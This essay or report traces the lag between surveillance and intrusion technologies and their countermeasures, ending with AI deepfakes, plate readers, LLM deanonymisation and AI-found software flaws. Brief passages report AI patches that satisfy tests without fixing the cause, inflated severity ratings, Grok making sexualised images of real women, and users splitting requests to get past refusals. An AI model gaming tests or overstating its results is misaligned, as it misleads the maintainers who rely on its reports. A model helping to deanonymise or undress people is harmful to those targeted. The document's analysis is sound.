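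| Hidden trackers | 2012–2021 | 2024, Florida (older laws in Texas and France) | | 2021, iPhone alerts | 2023, Android alerts | Press tests and lawsuits |

Some of these entries are judgements. Internet traffic has no date for effective legal coverage because the American act of 1986 did not prevent the mass collection that Snowden revealed. The computer crime laws are counted as effective, although prosecutors made little use of them before 1990.

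The first laws came surprisingly early, with a legislature acting before the later start date in six of the nine rows. Most of the delay came afterwards, when people had either a weak law that did not yet protect most of them or a technical defence that few used. A good explanation has to account mainly for this later delay.

### Trigger events

Many laws followed a scandal or a court ruling. New York restricted advertisers within a year of Abigail Roberson losing her court case, and Congress passed Title III the year after *Katz*. By the year after the ChoicePoint scandal, most Americans lived in states with breach notification laws.

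This explanation is partly circular, because an event counts as a trigger only if a countermeasure follows it. A fair test has to include the scandals that led to little change. New York's wiretapping scandals of 1916 and 1955 led to no lasting federal law, and the outcry over Samuel Dash's book came nine years before Title III. Britain passed no privacy statute after reporters walked into Gorden Kaye's hospital room. The Pegasus revelations brought an American blacklist, but spyware kept spreading. Hesse, on the other hand, passed its law before computer files had harmed many people.

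When a scandal led to a countermeasure, lawmakers often already had a proposal or model to work from. The judge who ruled against Roberson suggested a ban on such advertisements, the Supreme Court had set out what a wiretap law needed, and other states could copy California's notification law. A proposal is not enough by itself, though. British committees reported on data protection for years before Parliament acted.

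### Can newspapers predict a law?

A way of recognising trigger events in advance would avoid the circularity. In *Framing Matters*, Sheshadri, Hang and Singh (2018) looked for one in framing, the angle from which news presents an issue, using the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. For surveillance, they collected articles from 2003 to 2017 and picked out the words that best separated the later coverage from the earlier, including "Snowden", "devastating" and "abominable". Of 72 surveillance articles from 2014, 67 were about Snowden.

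A program predicted legislation from three figures for each year: the number of articles, how positive or negative they were, and how closely they resembled one another. Articles tend to be more alike during a scandal because everybody is writing about the same event. The program measured how much each figure had changed since the previous year and compared this with the changes typical of years with and without legislative activity. It classified 13 of 14 surveillance periods correctly, and five of seven for a data leak involving Facebook apps.

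Thirteen correct predictions out of fourteen prove little. Even if the periods were independent, the result would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 66 per cent to nearly 100. Sheshadri and colleagues describe 2003 to 2013 as a quiet period, so a person who predicted "no legislation" every time might have got about ten of the fourteen right. The periods are also not independent, because Snowden's leaks caused most of the change in both the news and the law, so the result is closer to one successful prediction than to thirteen.

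Newspapers also report on bills as they move through Congress, so the legislation may have caused some of the coverage that is supposed to predict it. The study counted laws that legislators debated as well as those they passed, so a correct prediction could be for a year in which they debated protections but passed none.

### Influential victims

Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, explain why the time a countermeasure takes should depend on who is harmed. When a harm is spread thinly across the public, few people lose enough to campaign against it, while the companies or agencies that benefit have a strong reason to defend it. For example, people recognised the health risks of leaded petrol in the 1920s, but industry lobbyists delayed regulation for more than fifty years.

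Congress moved much faster on deepfakes, realistic fake videos made by computer. About a year after they became widely known, it required the Director of National Intelligence to warn the congressional intelligence committees of foreign deepfakes aimed at American elections. Crootof and Ard call this law "self-protective" because the likely victims were politicians. California's breach notification law fits the same pattern, since in the breach that led to it, an intruder reached the payroll records of the state's own employees.

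The older cases fit less well. Roberson was an unknown teenager, yet her defeat in court led to a law. Alton Parker, a presidential candidate, complained about photographers and got nothing. The journalists whom governments targeted with Pegasus could publicise their case worldwide but still have no reliable protection.

The Supreme Court's main rulings against wiretapping came from appeals by smugglers, gamblers and a man convicted of conspiring to bribe officials. These defendants would have had little hope of persuading a legislature, but a court has to consider a person's case even if nobody likes him. Influence therefore seems to matter more when protection depends on legislators than when it depends on judges, although judges took decades to help defendants like these.

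### Who could change the product?

A company that controls a whole product can protect all its users with one decision. Apple included tracker alerts on the iPhone when it launched the AirTag, and WhatsApp encrypted the messages of a billion people. No single company controls email, and most email still has no end-to-end encryption. The web had no single owner either, and most desktop browsing wasn't encrypted until about 22 years after Netscape introduced encrypted connections.

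Control does not help if the company does not want to use it. New York's telephone company and the British Post Office could both have made tapping harder, but they helped the police. Tile sold trackers for ten years before it gave potential victims a way to scan for them. Control is also less useful against opponents who adapt, as spyware makers do.

### The work left to users

Engineers often had a defence long before ordinary people benefited from it. PGP came out 25 years before WhatsApp finished encrypting its users' messages. Programmers patched the flaws behind the Morris worm within about a day, but home computers had no comparable default protection for another 16 years. In both cases, somebody first had to free users from managing keys or installing patches themselves.

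This explanation is hard to separate from control of the product, because the company in control is usually the one that can remove the work. Let's Encrypt, which controlled neither the browsers nor the websites, is the best case for separating the two. It made certificates free and automated their installation, and most desktop browsing was encrypted little more than a year after Let's Encrypt opened to the public. Browser makers were also pressing websites to encrypt, so the change was not due to Let's Encrypt alone.

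The effort required of ordinary people explains little about the delay in wiretapping law. Section 605 required no effort from telephone users, but it still failed to protect them. Effort matters more when people must enforce a law themselves, which is why the fixed payments in the Illinois law helped.

### When the government wants the capability

A government that uses a surveillance technology has a reason to delay limits on it. Wiretapping fits this explanation very well. The Justice Department interpreted section 605 so that its own agents could keep tapping, and Britain had no wiretapping statute for more than a century. The explanation also fits spyware, whose buyers are governments, and the Illinois face recognition law, which exempts public agencies.

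Early data protection law is the main exception. Hesse's act of 1970 and the American Privacy Act of 1974 restricted government files but not those of private companies. Neither law made the government stop using computers, and Title III likewise let the police keep tapping telephones with a judge's approval. Governments seem more willing to accept rules for using a capability than to give it up.

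Governments can move quickly when a technology threatens their own power. The White House proposed the Clipper chip two years after PGP appeared, long before most people encrypted anything.

Nine cases are too few to measure how much each explanation contributes, especially when several apply to the same case. The slow response to wiretapping, for example, could be due to the government's interest in it, the secrecy of the taps, or the unpopularity of the people who challenged them. The strongest evidence is that control and ease of use speed up technical defences, because several products improved quickly once a company or non-profit did the work for users. Government interest is the best single explanation for why wiretapping law was weak, since officials left written records of how they got round it.

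### Do courts restore an earlier balance?

In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) proposes a theory of how judges respond to new technology. He starts from an imaginary "Year Zero", when neither criminals nor police had any tools. He argues that the US Supreme Court then tries to restore the earlier balance, tightening the rules on searches when a new technology makes evidence much easier for the police to obtain and loosening them when it makes evidence much harder to obtain.

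The US Supreme Court decided in 2001 that police need a warrant to point a heat-sensing device at a house, because the device could reveal details that police could previously have learned only by going inside. The Court had earlier relaxed the warrant rules for cars because suspects could quickly drive evidence away.

The telephone helped both criminals, who could plot without meeting, and the police, who could listen without entering a building. *Katz* protected what people say on the telephone, but in 1979 the Court left the numbers they dial unprotected. Kerr compares this distinction to one in the physical world, where the police may watch a suspect travel to a meeting but may not freely enter the room.

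The 39 years between *Olmstead* and *Katz* are hard to reconcile with the idea that the Court restores the balance. On that view, the Court should have restricted wiretapping in 1928. Brandeis proposed this in his dissent, but his side lost by one vote.

Kerr thinks the Court got *Olmstead* wrong because it ruled too early. *Olmstead* was the first reported criminal case in which federal agents had tapped telephones for evidence. A few years before the ruling, people still thought of the telephone mainly as a tool for business and emergencies. By the 1960s it had replaced many private meetings. Kerr argues that the Court should normally wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because an early mistake can take decades to correct and legislators are more likely to act if judges have not already dealt with the problem.

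This explains the Court's eventual change of mind better than its timing. By the time of *Katz*, most American homes had had a telephone for about twenty years. The history also gives little reason to hope that judges can leave the matter to legislators. In 1928, Taft invited Congress to act, and the result was section 605. Congress passed an effective law only after the justices had ruled in *Berger* and *Katz*, so those rulings seem to have helped legislation along. Kerr could fairly reply that *Olmstead* was itself a ruling, so nobody knows what Congress would have done if the Court had stayed silent.

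Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, doubts that the theory predicts much, because judges can choose different starting points. For example, anyone on the road could see smoke from the fires in eighteenth-century houses, so a judge who wanted to restore that balance might let the police use heat sensors without a warrant, the opposite of what the Court decided. Slobogin also points out that Kerr's description of the theory would fit either outcome of a then-pending case about month-long GPS tracking. If he is right, the theory can neither explain the 39-year delay nor be refuted by it.

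### The privacy panic cycle

Some sceptics think societies usually need no new law. Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, call the usual course of events the "privacy panic cycle". According to ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015), few people worry about a technology before it spreads, but then privacy advocates make exaggerated claims, which journalists and politicians amplify. The fear fades as people use the product and see its benefits, until most no longer think about it. Castro advises legislators to act on clear harm, not hypothetical harm.

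Fear of a technology can do harm by slowing its adoption. ITIF reports that seven in ten consumers said privacy concerns would stop them from using Google Glass, which are glasses with a built-in camera. It also partly blames privacy advocates for delays to smart electricity meters and electronic identification.

Radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips send a short code to a nearby reader. Frith recalls in *Radio-Frequency Identification* that consumer groups organised boycotts in the mid-2000s and that some evangelical Christians feared the chips were a sign of the Antichrist. People now use them in road tolls and contactless subway cards, mostly without thinking about it. The "X-ray Kodak fiend" of 1896 was even less of a threat, and most people have come to accept strangers' cameras without a general ban on street photography.

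But a fear may also fade because people acted on it. ITIF's *RFID* (2013) criticises California for backing away from putting RFID chips in driving licences. Because it did, nobody can say whether those licences would have caused harm. The US government never built the National Data Center that critics feared in 1966. In *Panic in Privacy City*, a post for New Zealand's privacy regulator, Henwood (2015) argues that such warnings help develop laws and norms and show designers which mistakes to avoid.

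Wiretapping is the strongest case against the panic cycle. Public concern faded between scandals while the tapping continued, because most people affected did not know about it. Waiting for clear harm before acting is a poor rule for a technology that works best when its victims don't notice it. The panellists at ITIF's launch event did agree that government surveillance needs more care than private products.

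Technology Liberation Front's sympathetic review, *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (2015), still criticizes Castro and McQuinn for avoiding the question of which harms would be serious enough to justify alarm. Without an answer, no one can use their theory to tell a panic from a justified warning until it is too late to act on the warning.

### The case against early rules

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues more broadly for restraint. People admire a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it. The Catholic Church at first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" but later published an index of forbidden books. In England, the Crown licensed printers and had censors read books before publication. In the 1950s, fear that comic books caused juvenile crime led American publishers to censor themselves.

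Dickinson thinks that general laws on injury, fraud and contracts can handle most new technologies. Legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, large companies can shape the rules in their favor, and agencies struggle to update existing rules. Small companies may also be unable to comply. Bluesky, for instance, stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required social networks to verify users' ages.

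Several historical cases support the warning. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act frightened honest security researchers for decades, Sweden's permit system for computerised files became unworkable, and American export rules left weak encryption in software long after the government had relaxed them.

But general law also failed repeatedly. Roberson lost because New York's judges found no right to privacy in the common law. English judges ruled that forgery law did not cover what the Prestel hackers did, and the judge in Malone said that telephone tapping clearly needed legislation. Relying on courts helps avoid hasty rules, but it is a slow way to protect many people. American courts spread the right to privacy far more slowly than legislatures spread breach notification laws.

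The cases support Dickinson's preference for general wording, since the fair information principles of 1973 have lasted well. But those principles needed legislation to become binding. The printing press is also a doubtful comparison, since the Church and the Crown were suppressing it because it threatened their own power. A law that stops the police from secretly listening to citizens has nearly the opposite purpose.

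Waiting to regulate a technology can also have permanent effects, because a dangerous design can become standard in the meantime. Many internet-connected appliances are vulnerable to hackers because nobody required better security early on, and their owners will not pay to replace them. Crootof and Ard point out that a temporary ban or a controlled trial can give regulators time to learn before a design becomes hard to change. They acknowledge that waiting sometimes saves effort. In the late 1960s and 1970s, for example, some lawyers proposed international rules for weather-control technologies, but the technologies never materialised.

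### Does "lag" excuse inaction?

Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme in science and technology studies, objects to the idea that technology moves ahead and law follows. According to the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, she argues that law and technology shape each other from the start. She also argues that believing law must always be late gives people a ready excuse for governing badly or not at all, a political objection that You On AI's *The Law-Lag Narrative* traces to her book *The Ethics of Invention* (2016).

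Sheila Jasanoff acknowledges that legal protection usually comes after a new technology, according to Times Higher Education's review of her book *The Ethics of Invention*. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she and two co-authors note that Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove some links about them, emerged only after 20 years of growing internet traffic. They think early users could not have foreseen the need for it, so societies should keep revisiting their rules as they learn.

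Wiretapping supports the objection about excuses. The agents who tapped Olmstead's telephones broke a state law, but the Supreme Court chose to accept their evidence, and officials later chose a convenient reading of section 605. Calling the next forty years a "lag" makes those decisions sound accidental. Law also shaped encryption, since export rules determined how strong a key Netscape could offer foreign customers.

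Measuring the delay is still useful because it shows how long people were exposed, although assigning blame requires a separate inquiry. A person whose telephone the police tapped in 1950 was equally unprotected whether Congress was slow or unwilling to act. The measurements also support Jasanoff's case by showing that long delays were not inevitable, since some protections took days and others took generations.

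### Have the delays become shorter?

Countermeasures appear to have become faster. At least forty years passed after the Brownie camera was introduced before most Americans had a recognised right to privacy. Title III, the federal wiretapping law, came 22 years after telephones reached half of American homes. More recently, most desktop browsing was encrypted within about seven years of the release of Firesheep, a tool for hijacking accounts over open Wi-Fi, and Android phones began warning of unknown AirTags little more than two years after the trackers were launched.

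The comparison is partly between laws and software updates. Phone alerts about secret tracking reach further than any law against it, and Kodak cameras could not be updated. The comparison also leaves out the longest recent delays, because those cases are unfinished. Any countermeasure completed so far for a capability that spread in 2021 took at most five years, and commercial spyware does not have a completed countermeasure yet.

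One way to reduce this problem is to check which technologies were followed within ten years by effective protection, whether by law or by default. If we count from the later dates in the table, internet traffic, computer intrusion and hidden trackers were, as were computerised files in the EU, but cameras, telephones and spyware were not. That looks like progress, with spyware as an exception.

The apparent progress depends heavily on the choice of start date, and most of it disappears with the earlier dates. Protecting internet traffic then takes about 17 years, countering trackers takes about 11, and establishing European data protection takes roughly three decades. Only computer intrusion still passes, because of state laws that prosecutors rarely used at first.

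Courts may now respond faster to new technology. According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr cites two Supreme Court rulings as proof that the justices have adopted his approach. In *Riley* (2014), seven years after the first iPhone, the Court generally required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, and in *Carpenter* (2018) it protected records of where a phone had been. But the justices did not have to overturn a mistake like *Olmstead* in *Riley*, so these rulings do not show that they would now correct such a mistake faster.

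## How quickly are AI surveillance and intrusion spreading, and how quickly are countermeasures arriving?

People were already doing much of what AI is now used for in surveillance and intrusion. The photographer whom Anthony Comstock arrested in 1888 was selling fake nudes, detectives could follow a car, and hackers found flaws by reading code. AI lets many more people do these things, faster and with less skill. The first countermeasures have mostly come quickly, but few protect most of the people at risk.

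### How many people use AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI popular, in November 2022. By October 2025 the company counted 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. In the United States, 57 per cent of adults told the Census Bureau in June 2025 that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

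| Technology | Available from | Reached half of Americans | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 1946 (homes with a telephone) | 70 |
| Web | 1991 | About 2000 (adults online) | 9 |
| AI chatbots | 2022 | By June 2025 (adults in households that had used AI) | At most 3 |

The comparison favors AI. Telephone companies had to run a wire to every house, and early web users had to buy a computer and a modem, but ChatGPT worked on devices that most people already owned. The Census Bureau also counted a single question to a chatbot in two months as AI use, whereas a household with a telephone could use it every day. The choice of start date favors AI too. If the count begins in 2020, when OpenAI first let outside programmers use GPT-3, AI took up to five years, which is still much faster than the telephone and somewhat faster than the web.

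Far fewer American employees use AI at work regularly than occasionally. Gallup polls found that the share who used it at least a few times a year rose from 21 per cent in the second quarter of 2023 to 50 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. By August 2026 it was 53 per cent, but Gallup found that only 32 per cent used AI a few times a week or more and 16 per cent used it daily. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a separate national survey, which found that 45.2 per cent of employed adults used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) for their jobs in May 2026. This use accounted for 6.3 per cent of all working hours, or about two and a half hours in every forty.

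Estimates for companies vary even more. Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that 24.6 per cent of American businesses used AI in late September 2026, up from 17.3 per cent the previous November. At that pace, the share would reach half in about three years. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69 per cent of firms used it. In a McKinsey survey, the share was close to nine in ten.

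These surveys cover different companies. The Census Bureau includes firms with one to four employees and asks only about the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the bureau's figures by firm size and finds AI use of 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The Census Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025 from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used for any purpose, so the jump at that date is not evidence of growth. Even at companies that use AI, managers may hardly use it themselves. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed averaged an hour and a half a week.

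None of these figures measures how many people AI puts at risk. A classmate can make a fake nude of a woman who does not use AI, just as the police could tap telephones long before most homes had one. Each lag therefore has to start when a particular capability spreads.

### Sexual deepfakes

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. By January 2018 a free program, FakeApp, let other people make them, but they needed a powerful computer, hundreds of pictures of the victim and a lot of time. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude removed those obstacles. It turned one photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in under a minute. Its makers withdrew it within days, after journalists wrote about it, but copies kept circulating. That year the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96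 per cent of them as non-consensual pornography.

The tools then moved to websites and messaging apps. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted 24 million visitors to 34 "nudify" services in September 2023. In a 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by the child protection group Thorn, about one in 17 said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them, and one in eight said they knew a victim. The survey relies on what young people were willing to report, so the true share could be higher or lower, but the harm had spread far beyond actresses.

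Virginia was the first state to respond. From July 2019, its law against sharing intimate pictures without consent also covered fakes. California gave victims a right to sue from January 2020. Other states followed one at a time, as they had with the privacy torts. Their laws differed in whether they covered adults, required prosecutors to prove malice, or let victims sue.

Two scandals helped produce the federal Take It Down Act. In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school made fake nudes of several classmates, and one girl's family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them, until a senator's office contacted the company. In January 2024 fake pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post got about 45 million views before the site removed it. The House of Representatives passed the act 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

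The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether real or computer-generated. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Websites and apps that host users' posts had a further year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't.

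The 48-hour removal duty addresses what victims usually want most, which is to stop the picture from spreading. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, fear that websites will delete lawful pictures to be safe, because the act doesn't penalize false requests or give the poster a right to object. The risk is real, particularly for small sites that can't examine each request. But if a picture stays up for two weeks while a company hears both parties, the victim has little privacy left to protect.

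American federal law still does not punish somebody who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it private. Warren and Brandeis's 1890 privacy proposal left the same gap. England and Wales made sharing sexual deepfakes a specific offence in January 2024 and closed the gap in early 2026, when a ban on making them took effect.

The British government had moved quickly after events on X. In late December 2025 users discovered that X's chatbot, Grok, would undress women in photographs if asked in a public reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised, so not all of these were nudes. X restricted the feature in mid-January, about three weeks after the abuse became common.

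The EU amended the AI Act, its main law on AI, to ban the tools themselves. Since 2 December 2026, companies have been forbidden to offer systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that make child abuse material. The ban can shut down a commercial website or remove an app from a store, but it can do little about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. People have been adapting open-weight image models to make pornography since 2022, and they can run copies on home computers without any company's permission.

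Grok and the open-weight models therefore fit the explanation that technical defences can arrive faster when someone controls the product. X took only three weeks because it could change Grok for everybody at once. Nobody can do this for software that is already on people's own computers, so authorities have to use the law against the individuals who use it.

### Searching camera networks

American police have used cameras that read licence plates since the early 2000s. Flock Safety, a company founded in Atlanta in 2017, made the cameras cheap enough for small towns and homeowners' associations, and linked the cameras together. Its software also records a car's make, colour, roof rack and bumper stickers, so an officer can look for a car without knowing its plate number. More recently, the company has let police search in plain language for, say, a white pickup with a ladder on its roof.

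Flock reports more than 20 billion license plate scans a month in over 5,000 communities. That is about 70 scans for every registered vehicle in the United States. Even if the system misread only one plate in a thousand, it would store 20 million wrong records every month.

More significantly, police can now search cameras far outside their own town. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff said he was worried about her safety. Other records showed local police running searches for federal immigration officers, who had no contract with Flock.

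Several states had passed laws on plate readers before Flock existed. California has required operators of plate readers to publish a privacy policy since 2016, lets people sue over misuse, and forbids its police to share the data with agencies in other states. Enforcement was slow, and the state's attorney general did not sue a city for sharing the data until the October 2025 case against El Cajon. Illinois has banned the use of plate records for immigration and abortion investigations since 2024. An audit there in August 2025 found that Flock had given US border officers access anyway, and the company then suspended its trials with federal agencies.

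In some places, cancelled contracts have curbed surveillance more than lawsuits have. Austin, Texas, let its plate-reader programme lapse in mid-2025, and Evanston, Illinois, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended theirs later that year. In February 2026 Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, dropped a plan to let the police request its customers' video through Flock, after a television advertisement about using a neighbourhood's cameras to find lost dogs alarmed many viewers. A city council can cancel a contract with one vote, but that protects people only from the city's own cameras, and thousands of other places still use plate readers.

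Courts have not yet supplied the missing protection. *Carpenter* (2018) protects records of where a phone has been, and two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, argued that the city's network of license plate readers reveals much the same information. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled against them because the city had too few cameras to reveal the whole of a person's movements. That reasoning suggests that a denser network might require a warrant, so protection could arrive only after the surveillance has become much more complete.

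Drivers have no practical technical defence against licence plate readers, because the law requires them to display a plate. Face recognition poses a similar problem for pedestrians, but a few places, such as Illinois, have more developed laws on it than on plate readers.

### Identifying writers and photographs

Language models have made it much easier to identify people who write online under a false name, many of whom assume nobody will take the trouble. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues asked models to guess eight things about the authors of 520 Reddit profiles, including age, income, occupation and home town. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one example, the model inferred that a writer lived in Melbourne because he complained about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual way of turning at a junction. People searching the web by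 hand were about as accurate, but took much longer and cost about a hundred times as much.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify people by name, rather than only guess their town and job. They took users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and had the model try to find the right page again. The model summarised the clues in each person's posts, searched for LinkedIn profiles similar in meaning to that summary, then compared the best candidates in detail and declined to answer when unsure.

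In the best result, the method correctly identified 68 per cent of the people (its recall), and 90 per cent of its answers were right (its precision). With 1,000 anonymous accounts, it would name about 756 people, 680 correctly and 76 wrongly. Older statistical methods identified almost nobody at the same precision. The test probably exaggerates the danger to careful people, since these users had chosen to reveal themselves and may have written more freely than a dissident would. People who are wrongly named could also be harmed, because a harasser or a secret police force may not check the answer.

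AI can work out where a photograph was taken even without the coordinates that phones attach to it. Weidi Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 photographs of people in everyday places. It located 60 per cent of them to within a mile of where they were taken, using details such as street layout, architecture and rubbish bins. With so few pictures, the true rate could be between about 45 and 74 per cent, and the researchers chose the pictures themselves.

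The legal responses are mostly older laws. In the EU, a company that identifies anonymous writers is processing personal data and needs a legal ground under the GDPR, but the regulation does not cover a private person acting for purely personal reasons. Laws against stalking and harassment apply to what someone does after finding a victim. Britain made it a crime in 2018 to re-identify people from data that an organisation has stripped of names, but a forum post under a pseudonym does not obviously qualify. The United States has no general rule on re-identification.

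Technical defences are also weak. Many social networks remove location tags from uploaded pictures, but a street sign in the picture can still reveal the location. AI companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests to identify people, but users can split the task into harmless-looking steps or use an open-weight model. Staab and other researchers have used language models to remove revealing details from posts, which lowers the accuracy of later guesses about the writer but does not protect the posts people have published over the past twenty years.

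### A flood of software flaws

Most known software flaws receive a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the entries for 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German technology site, gives a slightly lower count from one tracking site of 97,664 on 14 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

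The rise was steepest in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 entries in the first eight months of the year, or about 7,200 a month. If both trackers are right, the rate since then has been around 16,000 a month. Part of the longer-term growth is because more organisations can now issue the numbers. But this cannot explain such a sudden jump, and AI models became very good at finding flaws over the same period. On CyberGym, a test of how well models reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best scores rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

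Microsoft's monthly security fixes also surged. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports from counts by Cisco's security researchers that Microsoft published about 100 fixes a month before June 2026, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws fixed in October.

Attackers use only about 1.4 per cent of known flaws, according to VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, which has found the share stable. KIberblick notes that this still means 1,363 exploited flaws so far in 2026. Because the number of known flaws has doubled, a stable share means defenders face twice as many exploited flaws.

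Other counts suggest a different trend. Cisco found that published flaws had risen 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose only 37 per cent. If so, the exploited share has fallen by about a third. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100 per cent. The government's list is shorter and stricter than the commercial ones, which may account for some of the difference. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because changes in who can issue a CVE number affect only the published count. The safest reading is that attacks have increased, but no faster than the number of known flaws.

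Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner. In VulnCheck's data, half of the flaws exploited in 2025 were attacked within 120 days of publication. In the first half of 2026, that figure fell to 80 days. Some of the drop may be due to the surge in new flaws, which gives attackers more recent ones to choose from.

Criminals have begun to use AI for the attacks themselves. In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group identified the first "zero-day" exploit that it believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not had a chance to fix. The criminals who had it were planning a mass attack.

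### Project Glasswing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave selected companies and open-source projects early access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software, but did not release the model to the general public. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and publishes the results on a dashboard, so outsiders can follow this part of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without that work appearing on the dashboard.

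On 2 November the dashboard of Anthropic (2026) showed how the numbers shrink between finding a flaw and repairing it:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Fixed in a new release of the software | 629 |

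A model can search code day and night, so finding possible flaws depends mainly on how much computing power someone will pay for. Checking them takes people, because an engineer has to reproduce each problem, decide how serious it is and write a report that a stranger can follow. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step".

In the autumn Anthropic began to skip the outside check more often. It launched a scanner that open-source projects can sign up for, and sent some projects its unchecked findings in bulk. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to the projects' maintainers without an outside check, so the maintainers, who are often volunteers, had to check them themselves.

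The results at curl, a program that most internet-connected devices use to transfer data, suggest how much work this creates. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl had published 34 reports. Its developers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, and had yet to judge the other nine, so between 18 and 44 per cent were real. The outside firms had confirmed 94.2 per cent of what they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that somebody else had already reported or that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Claude also overstates how severe the flaws are. According to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), it rated 91.5 per cent of findings as critical or high, and maintainers agreed with that rating for only 51.3 per cent.

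VulnCheck, which has a product to sell, judges Glasswing harshly, partly because it uses the lower of two counts of repairs. Anthropic's ledger of individual findings marks 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The dashboard counts 629 repairs because it includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. KIberblick considers 629 the fairer number, and it is the better measure of protection, since a fix works even if nobody has updated the ledger. Even so, 629 repairs are only 12 per cent of the flaws reported and under 2 per cent of the candidates.

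Earlier versions of the dashboard let us compare the speeds. The Openwall security mailing list (2026) preserved the figures for 22 May, and Garrity recorded those for early September.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 18% | 12% |

Over the summer, Anthropic reported about 200 flaws a month and maintainers fixed about 90. In the autumn, those figures rose to about 1,500 and 115. A sevenfold increase in reports therefore raised repairs by roughly a quarter. At the autumn rate, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the existing backlog, though many of those reports will need no repair.

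### Why repairs take so long

A maintainer has to find the underlying mistake, fix it without breaking anything that depends on it, and test the result. In the spring, fixing a serious flaw from the Glasswing reports took about two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Since late October, the curl project has accepted reports of minor flaws only in public so that more people can help assess and fix them, although attackers can also read the reports.

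AI could in principle write the repairs as well. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by asking models from OpenAI and Anthropic to fix six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way of attacking the flaw and did not otherwise change how the program worked. Few of the repairs passed. The models often blocked one route and left another open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult flaws may not be typical, and the newest models came out after the experiment. Even so, maintainers understandably want to read an AI's repair before releasing it, which again takes time they do not have.

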